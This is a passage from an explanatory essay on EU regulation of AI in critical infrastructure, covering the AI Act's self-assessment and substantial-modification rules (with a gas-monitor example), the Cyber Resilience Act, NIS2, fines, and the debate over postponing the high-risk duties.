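The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which is also used on consumer products such as toys. No outside body has to assess the system first. The Commission can change this and require independent assessment, but it has to consider whether there would be enough assessors, which has been a problem for the Pentagon.

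The declaration carries more weight than the American software attestation because the supplier must have a file to support it. The file must identify the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, contain signed and dated test reports, and describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime. The supplier must keep it for ten years, and regulators can ask for it. An operator has no general right to see the file and would have to ask for access in its contract. Suppliers register high-risk infrastructure systems with national authorities rather than in the EU's database. This makes it harder for attackers to find out which utilities use which system, but it also prevents researchers and other customers from checking the entries.

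### What counts as a substantial modification

A change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if the supplier did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The supplier must then carry out a new assessment, even if the same customer continues to use the system, so the rule applies equally to hosted products.

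Under a separate provision, changes to systems that continue to learn after sale do not count if the supplier determined them in advance and described them in its technical documents. The provision mentions only these systems, but the general definition already excludes any change that the supplier planned. A supplier that retrains its model in the laboratory and releases a new version every few months should therefore benefit as well.

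Two updates to the gas monitor illustrate the distinction. The original model detected 98% of dangerous pressure rises in tests, and the supplier declared that figure in the instructions.

The first assessment covered the supplier's plan to retrain the model every six months on new sensor readings from the same network. It required the model to catch at least 97% of 2,000 recorded pressure rises, a minimum also given in the instructions. The retrained model catches 1,964, or 98.2%, so its true rate is very likely above 97% even allowing for chance. The supplier planned the change, the purpose is the same, and the new version passed, so the retraining is not a substantial modification. The supplier updates its file and sends out the new version.

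A year later the supplier switches to a cheaper model from another company, a change the first assessment did not cover. The new model catches 1,880 of the same 2,000 rises, or 94%, so it misses three times as many as the original did. The declared accuracy is now wrong, and the system may no longer be accurate enough for its purpose. The change therefore affects compliance, and the supplier needs a new assessment before it can put the changed system on the market. If the supplier finds that 94% is too low, it cannot lawfully sign the declaration.

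An unplanned model that also scores 98% is a harder case. The supplier could argue that compliance is unaffected because the system still meets every requirement. A regulator could answer that the old test reports describe a different model, so the supplier no longer has evidence that the system complies. The regulator's reading is better for safety, but the supplier's fits the legal wording at least as well. The supplier would have to test the new model anyway to know whether the change affected compliance, and that testing is much of the work of a new assessment. The danger is that a supplier will skip the testing and assume that nothing has changed.

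Suppliers also have an incentive to plan very broadly. A supplier might write that it "will replace the underlying model from time to time" and then treat every replacement as planned, although the Act requires the documents to describe each change in detail and explain how the system will stay compliant. The American regulator of medical devices reads such a plan before authorising it. In Europe, the supplier of an infrastructure system approves its own plan, and a regulator might not read it until after an accident.

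An urgent security fix could be delayed if it counted as a substantial modification, although most fixes would make the system more compliant and so would not normally count. A national authority could allow the modified system onto the market before the assessment was complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting important infrastructure. But the authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements, and this could take longer than the fix can wait.

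An operator that substantially modifies a system legally becomes its supplier. A utility that rewrote the gas monitor's standing instructions, or gave the monitor control of the valves, could become responsible for the conformity assessment, the technical file and the CE mark.

The Act also requires a supplier that rents a model from another company to have a written agreement with that company on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. In July the omnibus added a fine for breaching this duty. The agreement should help with the problem that weakened the GSA's contract clause, where a small software firm could not get a large developer to notify it of changes. The Act does not mention notice, but a supplier can hardly keep its file accurate if it does not know which model it is selling. Companies that release most kinds of software components for free under an open-source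 licence are exempt, but those that release general-purpose models are not.

### Secure by design under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It binds the manufacturer whether or not the product contains AI. Medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment have their own rules. From 11 December 2027 a manufacturer must assess the security risks of its product and, where they are relevant to those risks, build in features such as:

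- no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the product goes on sale
- secure settings by default, and a way to reset the product to its original state
- protection against unauthorised access, and as few openings for attackers as possible
- a record of relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to functions, which the user can switch off

After the sale, the manufacturer must provide free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. It must also keep a list of the product's main software components, test the product's security regularly and give outsiders a way to report flaws.

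Automatic security updates should be on by default where appropriate, but users must be able to turn off or postpone them. According to the law's explanatory text, automatic updates are unsuitable for industrial sites where they could interfere with operations.

Manufacturers must also deliver security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. This is probably the law's most valuable rule for operators that test their updates, because a utility could install a fix to the login software right away and leave the new model for next month. The rule is less useful for flaws in a model's weights, since fixing those usually means a new model.

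The law is less helpful about rollback. A manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version of its software may stop fixing older ones, as long as users can move to the newest version free of charge and without extra costs to adapt their systems. A utility might argue that two weeks of retesting is such a cost, but the wording seems to cover hardware and software, not engineers' time. Manufacturers may keep public archives of old versions but do not have to. Resetting a product to its original state could restore a working model but also bring back old security holes.

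The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also tell affected users. If criminals used hidden instructions to take over an AI agent in a water plant, the manufacturer would probably have to report the attack, but it would not have to report a model that simply gave worse advice.

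### The Cyber Resilience Act's own test for changes

The Cyber Resilience Act also uses the term "substantial modification" but defines it differently. A change counts if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose, regardless of its effect on accuracy. The same update can therefore be a substantial modification under one law but not the other, as would happen with a gas monitor that runs on the utility's own computers.

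| Update to the gas monitor | New assessment under the AI Act? | Substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining that passes its test | No | No, if security is unaffected |
| Unplanned model that misses three times as many pressure rises | Yes | Probably not |
| Patch for a hole in the login software | Normally no | No |
| Unplanned model that hidden instructions can manipulate more easily | Yes, if resistance to attack has suffered | Probably, for the same reason |
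| New ability to close valves by itself | Yes, unless the first assessment covered it | Yes, because the purpose has changed |

The omnibus clarifies the overlap between the laws. If a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and the manufacturer's declaration shows the necessary level of protection, the system also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The supplier must show separately that the system is accurate and robust. It can normally assess the system's security itself, as it does the other requirements. Some sensitive products, such as firewalls and smart meter gateways, must follow the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedures even if they are also high-risk AI systems.

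Purely hosted services mostly fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. If staff open the control-room assistant in an ordinary web browser, the supplier has not sold them a product in the law's sense. If the supplier sells a program that runs on the utility's computers but needs the supplier's own data centre to work, the law covers both the program and the processing done in the data centre. If the program sends its questions to another company's model, that company's service is probably not covered, because the supplier did not design it. The supplier must still take care when it builds other companies' components into its product.

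Somewhat oddly, this law gives the supplier of an installed model detailed duties about updates, although the utility can freeze and copy that model, but may give none to the supplier of a browser-based assistant, who can replace the assistant overnight.

### What NIS2 asks of operators

Hosted services instead fall under NIS2, a 2022 directive on the security of essential organisations. A directive binds member states, which must turn it into national law. NIS2 covers most medium-sized and large companies in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water, as well as cloud providers.

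Operators must manage the security risks from their direct suppliers. They have to consider each supplier's weaknesses, the quality of its products and how securely it develops them. They also need backups, a plan for keeping services running in a crisis, and a procedure for buying and maintaining systems securely. Managers must approve these measures and can be personally liable for breaches. A utility would have trouble defending a decision to buy the control-room assistant without asking who could change it.

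However, NIS2 does not list the terms that a utility must obtain from its suppliers. It is closer to the American grid standard on procurement than to the GSA's clause, because the operator has to manage the risk but the supplier does not have to give notice of a new model. A more detailed EU regulation from 2024 helps a little by requiring cloud companies, among others, to document changes to their systems and, depending on the risk, test those changes before making them. A supplier of hosted AI that counts as a cloud company would therefore have to keep a record when it replaced a model. But the tests concern the security of the service, so they need not include any questions about switching procedures.

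### Regulators and fines

National authorities will enforce the AI Act's rules for critical infrastructure. The omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems whose supplier also developed the underlying model, but not of safety components in infrastructure. A system's classification therefore determines its regulator as well as its supplier's duties. If Google sold a utility an assistant built on its own Gemini model, the AI Office would supervise it unless it were a safety component, in which case a national authority would. The two regulators could well disagree about how to classify it.

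This division makes sense for a gas network, because national regulators know their own infrastructure. But 27 authorities may interpret "substantial modification" differently, and one hosted model may serve customers in all of their countries.

| Law | Who can be fined | Highest fine for the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Suppliers and operators of high-risk AI | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
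| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers | €15 million or 2.5% |
| NIS2 | "Essential" organisations, such as large electricity companies | At least €10 million or 2% |

The higher of the two figures normally applies, but the AI Act uses the lower one for small companies and, since July, for somewhat larger ones known as small mid-caps. A supplier with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million for selling a substantially modified system without a new assessment, and one with a turnover of €5 million could owe up to €150,000. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which may worry a small supplier more than a fine would.

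Once the high-risk duties apply, suppliers will have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days but within two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The word "irreversible" could exclude most blackouts, since engineers usually restore the power. An incident that seriously harmed someone's health or property would still count, but a supplier could argue that a six-hour power cut that caused no such harm did not have to be reported at all.

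No authority has fined a supplier for breaking the AI Act's high-risk duties, because they do not apply yet. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty took effect less than three months ago. The Commission's best-known enforcement under NIS2 has been against governments. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass their national laws, and the following month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of them for not reporting full compliance. It sent 19 of them a further warning in May 2025.

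### Late standards and the argument over the delay

The AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to European standards. If a supplier follows an official standard, regulators must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Union cited the late arrival of these standards as a main reason for the postponement, along with delays in setting up national authorities. If the standards do not appear, the Commission can write its own specifications.

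The omnibus sets deadlines for some of the supporting guidance, but they leave suppliers little time. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its template for monitoring a system after sale. The infrastructure rules apply three months later, and a supplier will probably need longer than that to prepare its file.

Under the AI Act, a supplier of infrastructure AI can certify its own product even if the relevant standards are late. A supplier of face recognition or other biometric systems must go to an outside assessor when there is no standard to follow, but the Act has no such rule for gas or electricity systems. The supplier of a gas alarm could therefore decide for itself both what "appropriate" accuracy means and whether its product meets that requirement.

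The best argument for the delay is that if the duties had started in August 2026, each supplier would have chosen its own tests, and many national authorities would not have been ready to check them. Companies might have spent heavily on paperwork that a later standard made useless. The fixed dates also improve on the Commission's first proposal, under which nobody could have known exactly when the duties would begin.

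Some critics think the EU should have loosened the rules further. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave Brussels more time. She is right that postponing a duty does not make it easier to meet. For infrastructure, though, the narrower definition of a safety component is a substantive change, because it could remove many advisory systems from the high-risk rules.

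The case against the delay is that utilities are installing AI now and will run it for at least another year without the Act's duties on logs, testing and oversight. The exemption for existing systems could keep some of it outside the rules for much longer. The delay also rewards the slow preparation that caused it. If the standards are late again in 2027, companies will ask for another postponement and could cite this one as a precedent.

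The delay was reasonable for the parts of the Act that depend on measurement. There is no agreed way to measure the accuracy of a language model that answers questions about a gas network, and a rushed standard could be worse than none. But a supplier does not need a standard to record which model gave an answer, keep that record for six months and provide a way to switch the system off. The EU could have kept the 2026 date for those duties and postponed the rest. An operator that does not want to wait can write those duties into its next contract. The contract can also require the supplier to report and explain each decision that a new model is not a substantial modification.
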